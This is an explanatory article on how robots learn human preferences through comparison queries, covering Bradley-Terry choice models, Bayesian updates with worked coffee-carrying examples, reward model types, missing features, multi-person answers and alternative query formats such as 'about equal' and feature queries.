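# Preference elicitation for robots: active queries, comparisons and their limits

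## How a robot learns preferences by asking

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Decision analysts developed its basic methods in the twentieth century to advise people facing hard choices, such as whether to accept a risky medical treatment. Roboticists have since borrowed it to teach robots. A robot shows a person two ways of doing a task, the person picks the one they prefer, and a program revises its estimate of what the person values before the robot asks again. Once the estimate is good enough, the robot can use it to plan motions that nobody has shown it or rated.

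### Why a robot would ask

A robot that plans its own motions needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad. Engineers supply this as a *reward function*, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person likes better. Writing the rule by hand works badly for some tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two household examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The rule has to use the robot's sensor readings as its input, and it is unclear how anyone would define "clean" or "scrambled" in those terms. Engineers can easily write a simplified rule, but a robot that maximises it will often behave in ways the person doesn't like.

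Even when an engineer can list everything that matters, they still have to decide how much each thing counts against the others. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laundry-folding robot. Some households would accept sloppier folds to have the job finish sooner. The right balance between speed and neatness differs from one home to the next, so no single factory setting can suit all of them.

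The person could instead show the robot what to do. A *demonstration* is an example of the task that the person performs, often by guiding the robot's arm. A program can then infer a reward function that would explain the demonstration (inverse reinforcement learning). Research arms commonly have seven joints, however, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which people found such machines too difficult to operate by hand. Better controls would not solve the problem entirely. Most adults already know how to control a car, but the same paper cites work in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did, so a car that copied their demonstrations would have learned a style they didn't want.

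People also struggle to attend to everything at once while they demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a person who teaches an arm to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a bystander. The demonstrations then give good evidence about how the arm should behave around a laptop on the table, but poor evidence about how it should behave around the bystander.

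Comparing two attempts at a task is easier than demonstrating it. Someone who can't steer a seven-joint arm smoothly around a laptop can usually watch two attempts and name the better one, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives this as a main reason for the wide use of comparisons in robot learning. But each answer provides very little information. *APReL*, a paper by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh that presents a software library for these methods, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one option and slows down in the other. Whichever the person picks, the robot learns at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Much of the research therefore concerns *active querying*, which means choosing each question based on what its answer is likely to teach the robot.

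### What the robot is trying to learn

A *trajectory* is one complete run of robot behaviour. For an arm that moves a cup, it includes every joint position and motor command between lifting the cup and setting it down. Nobody has preferences about each of those numbers, so the robot summarises a trajectory by a few *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed or distance from a person. The coffee scene that Merker and colleagues simulate has four features that matter to the task: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which should not affect how the arm moves. The robot still has to handle them, because a camera image doesn't show which objects people care about.

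The reward function then needs to state how much each feature counts. The standard form is a weighted sum:

R = w·φ

Here φ (phi) is the list of a trajectory's feature values, and w is the list of *weights*, numbers that set how much each feature counts. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. With a weight of 3 on clearance and 1 on speed, a trajectory with clearance 0.5 and speed 0.8 scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.3. Some systems compute φ by adding up feature values over every moment of the trajectory, while others measure the trajectory as a whole, for instance by its average speed. Either way, an engineer usually chooses the features beforehand, and the robot learns only the weights.

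The weighted sum is a fairly strong assumption about a person. It implies that they trade one feature against another at a constant rate, so an extra centimetre of clearance is worth the same number of seconds whether the cup passes two centimetres from the laptop or fifty. It can't represent preferences that depend on a combination of features, such as minding speed only when the cup is near the keyboard. Anything missing from φ has no effect on the sum.

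Researchers disagree about how restrictive a linear reward is. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends the linear form because the features can be arbitrarily complex; a designer could, for example, replace raw distance with a measure that stops rising after twenty centimetres. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, call the linear form highly restrictive. In their example, a robot plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount. The speed and angle of the shot determine where the ball goes, yet no weighted sum of speed and angle can express an arbitrary ranking of the eight targets. A linear reward would need many more features, such as the distance to each target. I think both sides are right about the mathematics, but the defence still requires someone to invent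 the complex features. The linear form survives mostly because, as a footnote in the *APReL* paper explains, it keeps later calculations manageable.

### How an answer becomes evidence

A *query* is a question the robot puts to a person, usually a set of trajectories to choose from. A *comparison* is a query with two options, which the person answers by naming the better one. If people always named the option with the higher reward, each answer would eliminate every set of weights that ranks the options the other way round. But people slip, and they waver when two options are about equally good. The robot therefore needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person wants. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

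P(the person picks A) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)])), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. When the rewards are equal, the chance of picking A is 50%. As R(A) rises above R(B), the chance approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

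The *rationality parameter*, β (beta), sets how closely the person's answers follow the reward. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and at very large β the person almost never errs. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling every weight has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so the robot cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person is erratic with strong preferences or steady with mild ones. Researchers therefore fix the scale of the weights by convention. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues cap the overall length of the list of weights at 1. Tung and colleagues do the same and leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

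The Bradley-Terry model describes a person who observes both trajectories, adds up the reward of each under their own reward function, and compares the totals with some noise. Under the model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between the totals and shrinks as the gap widens. A choice between two terrible options is therefore as reliable as a choice between two excellent ones with the same gap, and the order of the options and the person's fatigue have no effect.

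Several groups have changed the parts of the model that seem least realistic. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, because people press the wrong button at a steady rate even when the choice is obvious. This limits the chance of picking the better option to 95%. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use the probit model, which takes its S-shaped curve from the normal distribution and gives similar predictions. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β for each query, so that a feature the person ignored drops out of the calculation for that answer. Other researchers doubt that people compare total rewards.

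### One question, worked through

The remaining ingredient is the *belief*, the robot's probability distribution over possible weights. A small example shows how an answer changes it.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee past an open laptop. Each trajectory has two features, clearance from the laptop and speed, both scored from 0 to 1. For simplicity, assume there are only three kinds of person. The careful person has weights (3, 1) for clearance and speed, the balanced person has (2, 2), and the hurried person has (1, 3). Before asking any questions, the robot treats all three as equally likely.

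The robot shows two trajectories. In option A, with features (1, 0), the arm moves slowly and swings wide of the laptop. In option B, with features (0, 1), it moves quickly and passes directly over the keyboard. A careful person values A at 3 and B at 1, a difference of 2, so with β = 1 they pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. A balanced person values both at 2 and picks A half the time. A hurried person picks A with probability 0.12.

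If the answer is A, the robot updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies its earlier probability for each candidate by the chance of getting answer A if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Candidate | Weights (clearance, speed) | Belief before | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of answering A | Belief after the answer A |
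|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (3, 1) | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Balanced | (2, 2) | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hurried | (1, 3) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The probability of the balanced candidate has not changed. Averaged over all three candidates, the chance of answer A was 0.50, the same as for a balanced person, so the answer is no evidence for or against that candidate. The hurried candidate has lost most of its probability but is still possible, since about one hurried person in eight would also have answered A. The robot can already use the new belief to plan. The average weights are now about 2.5 for clearance and 1.5 for speed, instead of 2 and 2, so a planner using them would accept a slower route than before for the same gain in clearance.

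If the robot repeated the question and heard A again, the belief would move to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. If it heard B, the two answers would cancel out for the careful and hurried candidates, leaving each at 0.23 and the balanced candidate at 0.54. This is sensible, because a person who answers both ways probably finds the choice close. But a person who wasn't paying attention could give the same pair of answers, and the robot would draw the same conclusion.

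The choice of β determines how quickly the robot becomes confident about the person's preferences. With β = 5, the single answer A would have changed the belief to 0.67 for careful, 0.33 for balanced and almost 0 for hurried. With β = 0.1, the figures would have been 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If β is too high, one accidental answer can badly mislead the robot, while a value that is too low means the person has to answer many questions.

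Real weights vary continuously, and the belief over them seldom has a neat formula. Programs usually store it as a large collection of sampled weight lists, with more samples where the belief is higher. The procedure is otherwise the one above, in a loop:

1. Start from a belief. Tung and colleagues begin with every set of weights equally likely; Bıyık, Losey and colleagues first collect a few demonstrations and let those shape the starting belief.
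2. Choose a query. The selection rules differ, but they generally look for options that the remaining candidates would rank differently.
3. Show the options and take the person's answer.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.
5. Return to step 2 or stop. Tung and colleagues stop after a fixed number of questions, while the procedure of Bıyık, Losey and colleagues ends when no available question is worth the trouble of answering it.

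A planning program then searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under the learned weights. The robot can reuse these weights at a new table with the laptop in a different place, which is the main advantage of learning a reward function over memorising a favourite motion.

### Where the method came from

The loop is older than its use in robotics. Since at least the 1940s, economists and decision analysts have asked people structured questions to measure *utility*, a number that expresses how much a person values an outcome. The classic question is called the standard gamble. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a medical version, in which a patient imagines living with a health condition and says whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer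 varies p until the answer changes. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the value of p at that point is the patient's utility for the condition.

In the prenatal testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied, more than 70 combinations of test, result and later pregnancy remained after they had removed the implausible ones, too many for a patient to face a full series of gambles about each. They proposed to treat the patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which they could estimate from earlier patients. Their program picks the question with the highest expected value for the decision at hand, updates the distribution after the answer, and stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation immediately is below a threshold. The robot follows the same loop, except that its questions are about trajectories. *A POMDP Formulation of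 Preference Elicitation Problems* took up the trade-off between the user's effort and the quality of the decision (a POMDP is a mathematical model of acting step by step with incomplete information). It points out that a good decision rarely requires full knowledge of someone's preferences, because utilities for impossible outcomes are irrelevant and many of the rest barely affect the choice.

Two groups applied active questions of this kind to trajectories in 2012. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had robot swarms in mind. An expert can recognise a good swarm, but can hardly write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its part. Instead, the robot shows one new behaviour per round and the expert says whether it beats the best so far. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient, the method needed about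 15 rounds to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert demonstration. Akrour and colleagues say preference elicitation inspired how they choose which behaviour to show.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked less of the expert in each question. The expert compares two short runs from the same starting point, only ten time steps long in three of the four test problems. Their program models the answers as noisy and keeps a probability distribution over the behaviour the expert has in mind. They found that choosing the questions actively could be substantially more efficient than asking at random. Both 2012 papers used a program in place of the human expert. That was a reasonable way to begin, but the results show only how well the learning works when the answers follow a known rule, not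 how well people would answer.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, combined a linear reward, comparisons between two trajectories, and a robot that composes its own questions, a form that most later robot studies use. Their program generated pairs of driving manoeuvres that a real car could perform among other moving cars, and chose the pairs that would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In simulation, this found the desired reward faster than asking without active selection. They then ran a study with real people.

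In the same year, Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-designed features. A neural network computed the reward directly from the robot's observations and actions, while a second network practised the task by trial and error to earn that reward. People compared *segments*, pieces of a trajectory one to two seconds long. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human feedback took 30 minutes to 5 hours of a person's time. Contractors gave 700 answers for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. With about an hour of feedback, the method also produced behaviours, including a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward.

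People can give hundreds of quick answers about a simulation, but someone standing beside a physical arm, waiting for it to perform each option, will tolerate far fewer questions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues add that neural networks have so many parameters to learn that active querying loses much of its advantage. This is probably why the 2026 robot studies by Tung and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues still use the weighted sum.

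### What the loop takes for granted

The arithmetic in the coffee example is correct for any person, but we need three assumptions to conclude that 0.59 describes the actual person.

One assumption is that the robot can represent what matters to the person. Suppose the person chose option A because the cup stayed level, but the robot has no feature for tilt. It can compare the options only on clearance and speed, so it attributes the choice to clearance. It may then carry the next cup in a wide arc around the laptop with the cup tilted, and more questions of the same kind would only increase its confidence in this mistaken explanation.

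This method also relies on the person understanding the question. The program represents the difference between options A and B as two numbers, but the person sees a large machine move in two different ways and might be watching its elbow. Merker and colleagues argue that the limits on attention that spoil demonstrations also affect comparisons, and that people need to know what to look at when they answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a related complication in their set-up. Their clips generally began from different positions, so a person could easily prefer a clip just because the robot started in a better position.

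Finally, the person must have a stable answer to give. When the robot applies Bayes' rule, it multiplies the evidence from successive answers, which assumes that each answer depends only on the options shown and on one fixed set of weights. Decision analysts had grounds to doubt this assumption before robots began asking such questions. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation techniques produce very different results for the same person, and that the utility an interviewer arrives at depends on the order in which the interviewer varies the odds. A significant share of people give inconsistent answers even after training. Those questions concerned illness and death, where one might expect people to know their preferences, but many people will never have considered how much clearance a robot should give a laptop before being asked.

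## Choosing what the robot is able to learn

Before the robot asks its first question, a designer decides which reward functions it will consider. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among these candidates. The coffee example had three, so whatever the person answered, the robot could only conclude that they were careful, balanced, hurried or some blend. A larger set covers more kinds of people, but the robot needs more answers to find the right reward function.

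### Four kinds of reward model

A weighted sum of hand-coded features needs the fewest answers. The coffee scene that Merker and colleagues simulate has four relevant features, and fixing the overall scale of their weights leaves three numbers to find. To locate each within a tenth of its range, the robot must pick out one possibility in a thousand. Ten perfect answers could do that, since each at best halves the possibilities. People make mistakes and few questions split the possibilities evenly, so the real number is higher, but probably in the tens rather than the hundreds.

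A weighted sum cannot favour the middle of a range, however. If extra speed earns any reward at all, the fastest shot earns the most, so in the mini-golf task a robot with a linear reward always aims near the edge of the area it can reach. In an earlier paper on that task, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weights with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. The designer specifies only how closely the rewards of two trajectories should resemble each other, given how far apart their features are:

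similarity = exp(−θ ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²)

This equals 1 when the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by θ. (The full version also fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero, because answers reveal only differences in reward.) When a person prefers a medium-speed shot, the estimated reward rises for that shot and, to a lesser extent, for similar shots, so the reward can peak at any feature values.

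Ten people scored the eight golf targets and then answered 15 comparisons for each method. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, and the linear model predicted 62%. The robot then played the shot that each model rated highest. On average, people gave the Gaussian process's shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's shot 3.4. These ratings are better evidence than the prediction results, because the prediction test had only five questions per person. A Gaussian process that learned from 15 random questions also predicted 62% of answers, so the extra flexibility improved prediction only when the questions were well chosen. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. Gaussian processes also become slow to compute with many features, and someone still has to design those features.

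A neural network that works from raw joint and object positions can express almost anything that depends on them, but training it can take many answers. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 for each simulated task. For the simulated arm in *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers, and the network's first layer alone has about two million adjustable weights. Many different settings of those weights will fit the same answers. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. A network could equally well learn that the person likes upright cups or curved paths. Only a large and varied set of examples rules these explanations out.

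In their 2023 experiments, Bobu and colleagues trained networks on the preferences of simulated people, then reused the networks' internal features to learn the preferences of new people. Features from a network with random, untrained weights often worked better, apparently because the trained networks had picked up coincidences in the answers.

The remaining option is to learn the features separately, from input that people give for that purpose, and put a small reward model on top. (Large pretrained models, which a later section covers, can also supply a reward.)

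| Reward model | What it can express | Answers in one study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of hand-coded features | Constant trade-offs between the listed features | 15 comparisons per person (Bıyık and colleagues) | Always favours extremes |
| Gaussian process on hand-coded features | Smooth functions of a few features, with peaks anywhere | 15 comparisons per person (Bıyık and colleagues) | Slow with many features |
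| Neural network on raw data | Almost anything that depends on its inputs | 700 comparisons per task (Christiano and colleagues) | Learns coincidences |
| Learned features with a reward model on top | Whatever the learned features capture | 1,000 similarity judgements shared by ten people, then 70 comparisons each (Bobu and colleagues, 2023) | People must first teach the features |

### When the person cares about something else

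Suppose the person waiting for coffee is on a phone call and mainly wants the arm to be quiet. The robot has features for clearance and speed, but none for noise. Its conclusions about the person's preferences will depend on how noise happens to correlate with those two features in the questions it asks.

Noise might be unrelated to clearance and speed. The robot shows ten pairs of motions, each pair with the same feature values as options A and B in the earlier example. The person always picks the quieter motion, which is A five times and B five times, so the answers look random. With equal prior probabilities and β = 1, Bayes' rule gives the balanced candidate a probability of 97%. The robot is then almost certain how this person trades clearance against speed, though they never considered either.

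If the slow, wide motion is always the quieter one, the robot attributes the choice to clearance, as it did when the person wanted a level cup. After the person has chosen A ten times, the robot is more than 99% certain that the person is careful.

To expose either mistake, a question would have to show two motions with equal clearance and speed, one loud and one quiet. But every candidate gives those motions equal rewards and predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the belief stays the same whatever the person says. A program that selects questions for what they teach about the weights will therefore never choose this one. If it did, and the person picked the quiet motion ten times out of ten, every candidate would have given that run of answers a probability of about one in a thousand. (An *underspecified feature* is a different problem, in which the robot has the feature but earlier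 teaching did not convey how much it matters.)

### Noticing that no candidate fits

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies the same mistake when people correct a robot by pushing it. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further from her body, and the push also lowers the arm a little. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, so it learns to move closer to the table.

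Their remedy is to estimate the rationality parameter β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. The robot compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, u*:

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the arm lower will push roughly straight down, so the two efforts are close and β is large. A hard sideways push that lowers the arm slightly gives a small β, which suggests the person wanted something else. The robot then updates its weights very little.

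Twelve people corrected a real robot arm on four cup-carrying tasks, after the researchers showed them the path to aim for. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, discounting pushes it couldn't explain brought its behaviour significantly closer to the intended path than learning from every push. The methods did equally well in the other two tasks. The gain is modest because the robot avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

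Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. Their program considers 19 weight lists and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of every combination. If low values of β are most likely for every weight list, none of the lists explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Confidence was low throughout when they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for.

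From a different starting position, though, some demonstrations that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. The robot attributed those demonstrations to the laptop feature with high confidence. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, because other people had ignored the laptop. Varied input can therefore expose a false explanation, but more flexible reward models need much more of it, since some reward they can represent will nearly always fit. Bobu and colleagues also note that low confidence may mean the choice model is wrong rather than that a feature is missing.

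A detector gets less information from comparisons than from pushes, because an answer has no measurable effort. The ten evenly split answers in the noise example fit a balanced person with any β exactly as well as they fit someone who answers at random. The robot would learn more from a pair in which one motion has both more clearance and more speed. If the two motions have features (1, 1) and (0, 0), all three candidates predict that the person will pick the better one 98% of the time. Someone who keeps choosing the other motion either is acting on a concern the robot cannot represent or has misunderstood the question.

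### Teaching the robot new features

Once the robot suspects a gap, it can ask the person to fill it. In the 2022 method of Bobu and colleagues, the robot asks for *feature traces* when its confidence is low. To teach it how close its hand is to a laptop, the person places the hand directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature's value should be higher at each position than at every later one, so a trace of 31 positions, the average length in their data, supplies 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model uses for preferences.

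An expert could teach the simpler features, height above a table and distance from a laptop, with about four traces each, but needed more for a feature that discouraged passing between two objects. Twelve non-experts then gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, and their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. But when non-experts taught every feature from scratch, the advantage over learning a reward directly from demonstrations was less clear. The person must also know what is missing and be able to trace it through space. The networks received positions and orientations but no speeds or motor commands, so the person on the phone could not have taught this system about motor noise.

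People who can't name a feature may still recognise when two motions are alike. This is the idea behind the similarity questions in the 2023 study by Bobu and colleagues. A person sees three trajectories and picks the two most similar, and a network learns a list of features that places those two close together and the third further away. The training penalty, called a triplet loss, is:

loss = max[d(similar pair) − d(odd one out) + α, 0]

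Here d is the squared distance between two feature lists, and α is a margin. The penalty is zero once the odd one out is at least α further away than the matching trajectory. A careful person and a hurried one can agree on which motions are alike, so the robot can pool their judgements and learn each person's preferences afterwards.

In the arm simulation, the method did no better than the other methods with 100 judgements, but it beat all of them with 1,000. In a study with ten people, who each gave 100 similarity judgements and 100 preference answers, the features again predicted preferences better than those of an untrained network, but by much less than in simulation. They predicted a person's preferences about as well when the researchers left out that person's similarity judgements. The task was easier than it would be in a real home in one respect, because the researchers told participants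 beforehand which two features mattered. Even so, some participants struggled to decide which motions were more alike when both features changed.

A thousand judgements is a lot of work for people who only want to set up their robot. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, avoided the extra task by recording what people did while they customised a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps to find lost items. They chose from 5,192 videos for its screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements to show, for example, that Kuri was searching or had found something. A search page displayed up to 100 options at a time, and participants picked the ones that looked interesting to try out on the robot.

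The method treats the options a person tried as one group and those they passed over as another. It draws two options from one group and one from the other, then applies the triplet loss. Participants tried an average of 73 options, at about nine seconds per trial. They could also use a page where they picked the best of three options, and each answer there took 27 seconds.

To test the features, the researchers asked 42 other people to rank sets of five signals. For videos and sounds, a neural reward model predicted these rankings best when it used features that combined exploration data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the signals. For head movements, features from an untrained network tied for first place. The researchers also fitted linear rewards for each of the three signal types, using feature lists of five lengths. Versions of the new method came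 first in 13 of these 15 tests.

That count overstates the method's advantage a little, since three of the seven competing feature sets were versions of it. If all seven had been equally good, one of the three would have come first in about six tests. One of them came first in thirteen, but no single version won everywhere, and using exploration data alone sometimes gave very poor results. The highest of the 15 scores was 0.44, where 1 means that the learned weights matched the person's true weights throughout. The researchers took those true weights from the features of each person's favourite signal, so the test could not detect anything that the features left out.

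Dennler and colleagues expect the method to work less well for people who already know their robot and have no reason to explore. The method also depends on summaries that people can scan quickly. People can judge many videos from a single still frame, but a hundred ways of carrying coffee past a laptop would be hard to summarise.

### When the answers come from several people

Ten answers that split five and five could also come from two people who share a kitchen, one careful and one hurried. The robot would settle on the balanced candidate, which fits neither person. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one holds cooked meals and the bottom one holds toys. People reasonably disagree about which to use, and a robot that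 fits one reward function to all their answers is likely to fail.

When a robot learns from two people with opposite tastes, it has to learn two reward functions and the share of answers that comes from each. A single, more flexible reward function is not enough, because the two people's answers contradict each other. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) contrasts this case with one driver who likes both aggressive and timid driving better than anything in between. That driver's answers are consistent, so one nonlinear reward function can describe their preferences.

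Comparisons alone may be unable to separate the preferences of people who share a robot. If two people have exactly opposite weights and answer equally often, and the robot doesn't know who is answering, their choices average out to 50% for every possible pair. When one picks A with a probability of 80%, for example, the other picks it with a probability of 20%. No number of comparisons will distinguish this household from one person answering at random, but rankings of three motions can. Given slow, medium and fast motions, one person will usually rank them in that order and the other in reverse, so medium will rarely come first, whereas someone ranking at random would put it first a third of the time.

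Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank K trajectories. Their choice model assumes that a person picks a favourite, then the best of the rest, and so on, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited answers, this is enough to identify M reward functions, except in unusual cases, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is the factorial. Rankings of six trajectories are enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. In simulations with 100 pairs of people and 15 rankings per pair, the typical error of a single reward function hardly changed as answers came in, while the error of the two-function model fell.

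They then tested the two-function model with real people, comparing questions chosen for their expected information with random ones. Twenty-four people, told to prefer either a soft landing or a long flight, ranked attempts at a simulated moon landing. Another 26, in pairs, ranked videos of the banana task by their own preferences. Choosing questions for their expected information cut the data needed by about 35% in the first study and 10% in the second, though each question still required ranking six trajectories.

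The designer also has to tell the program how many reward functions to look for. The researchers suggest trying several numbers and seeing which works best. If the robot knows who is answering, it could learn a separate reward for each person, but it would have fewer answers for each one. Even one reward per person might not be enough, because a driver who is usually timid may want to go faster when late.

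## Choosing the kind of question

So far the robot has mostly shown a person two motions and asked which is better. It could also ask how much better one is, or what made it better, and it could show one motion or five instead of two. These questions differ in how much the robot can learn from an answer and in how much watching and thinking the person has to do.

### How much one answer can convey

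A question with N possible answers provides at most log₂ N bits of information. For a comparison, the limit is one bit. If the person picks the best of K motions, the limit is log₂ K. If they rank all K, it is log₂(K!), because K motions can appear in K! orders. With five motions, picking the best provides at most 2.3 bits and a full ranking at most 6.9.

Most answers give much less information than these limits allow, because people answer noisily and the robot can often partly predict their answers. In the coffee example, with three equally likely candidates and β = 1, asking a person to compare the slow, wide motion with the fast, direct one yields about 0.32 bits on average.

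*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compares ranking all the options with picking the best one. It uses two simulated tasks, driving and landing on the moon, and a program answered the queries in place of a person. The robot learned faster from rankings, whether each query had three options or five. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, which fits the limits on how much information each answer can carry, 2.6 and 2.3 bits respectively. Three options also take less time to watch, because an arm can perform only one motion at a time. However, the simulated person ordered the worst options as carefully as the best, which a real person might not do.

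The robot could also ask for a *graded comparison*, in which the person says how much better one option is. Bıyık and colleagues, in their work on combining demonstrations with comparisons, leave this for future research and note that it would need a better choice model. One difficulty is that people mean different amounts by "much better". Someone with strong preferences and someone who just uses strong words could give identical answers, so the program would have to learn both each person's weights and how that person uses the scale.

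### Letting people say "about equal"

A forced choice between two equally good motions produces a coin flip, and the robot can't distinguish that coin flip from a real preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "about equal", using a choice model adapted from one published in 1977:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

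Here δ (delta) is the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice. The threshold is gradual, so the person names A half the time when A leads by exactly δ, and more often as the lead grows. With δ = 0 the person never answers "about equal", and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

The next table applies the model to the coffee question with δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues use in their experiments. As before, each candidate starts with a probability of 0.33.

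| Candidate | Chance of "A" | Chance of "about equal" | Chance of "B" | Belief after "A" | Belief after "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Balanced | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Hurried | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

One answer of "about equal" raises the probability of the balanced candidate to 0.51. With forced choices, the robot needed two contradictory answers to reach 0.54. An answer of "A" is also stronger evidence than before, because a person who found the choice close could have said so. It now raises the careful candidate to 0.70 instead of 0.59. On average, the question now provides 0.39 bits of information instead of 0.32.

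In simulations of four tasks, the extra answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and helped the robot learn faster. However, the simulated people followed the formula exactly, and the same researchers used forced choices when they tested their questions on real people. A real person might also say "about equal" because they were tired or missed the difference, and the robot would treat this as evidence of balanced preferences. People probably also differ in how small a difference they notice. An extended version of the method can handle this by estimating δ for each person along with their weights.

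### When one option is faster and the other is safer

The answer "about equal" helps when a person has little preference between two motions. It helps less when each motion is much better than the other in a different way. In the coffee question, A is safer and B is faster. A person with a settled view of how much speed to give up for safety can answer, and the robot learns about that trade-off. But someone without a settled view may think mainly about the laptop on one question and about the wait on the next. The robot would infer from the inconsistent answers that the person gives safety and speed similar weight or is careless.

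The robot also has trouble interpreting a choice when the options differ in many ways. If the person picks A, the robot learns that w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) is probably positive, which is a single inequality with one unknown weight per feature.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it correctly uses a spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and the robot can't infer from their choice alone whether hygiene or the dropped toast decided it.

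More verdicts of the same kind can eventually separate the explanations, provided the options vary enough. Asking the person directly may be quicker.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a *feature query* to each comparison. After naming the better trajectory, the person picks the feature that was most responsible for their preference. The choice model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward:

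P(the person names feature f) = exp(β w_f |φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)|)

The program multiplies each feature's weight by the size of the difference between the two options on that feature. The denominator adds up the same expression for every feature, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

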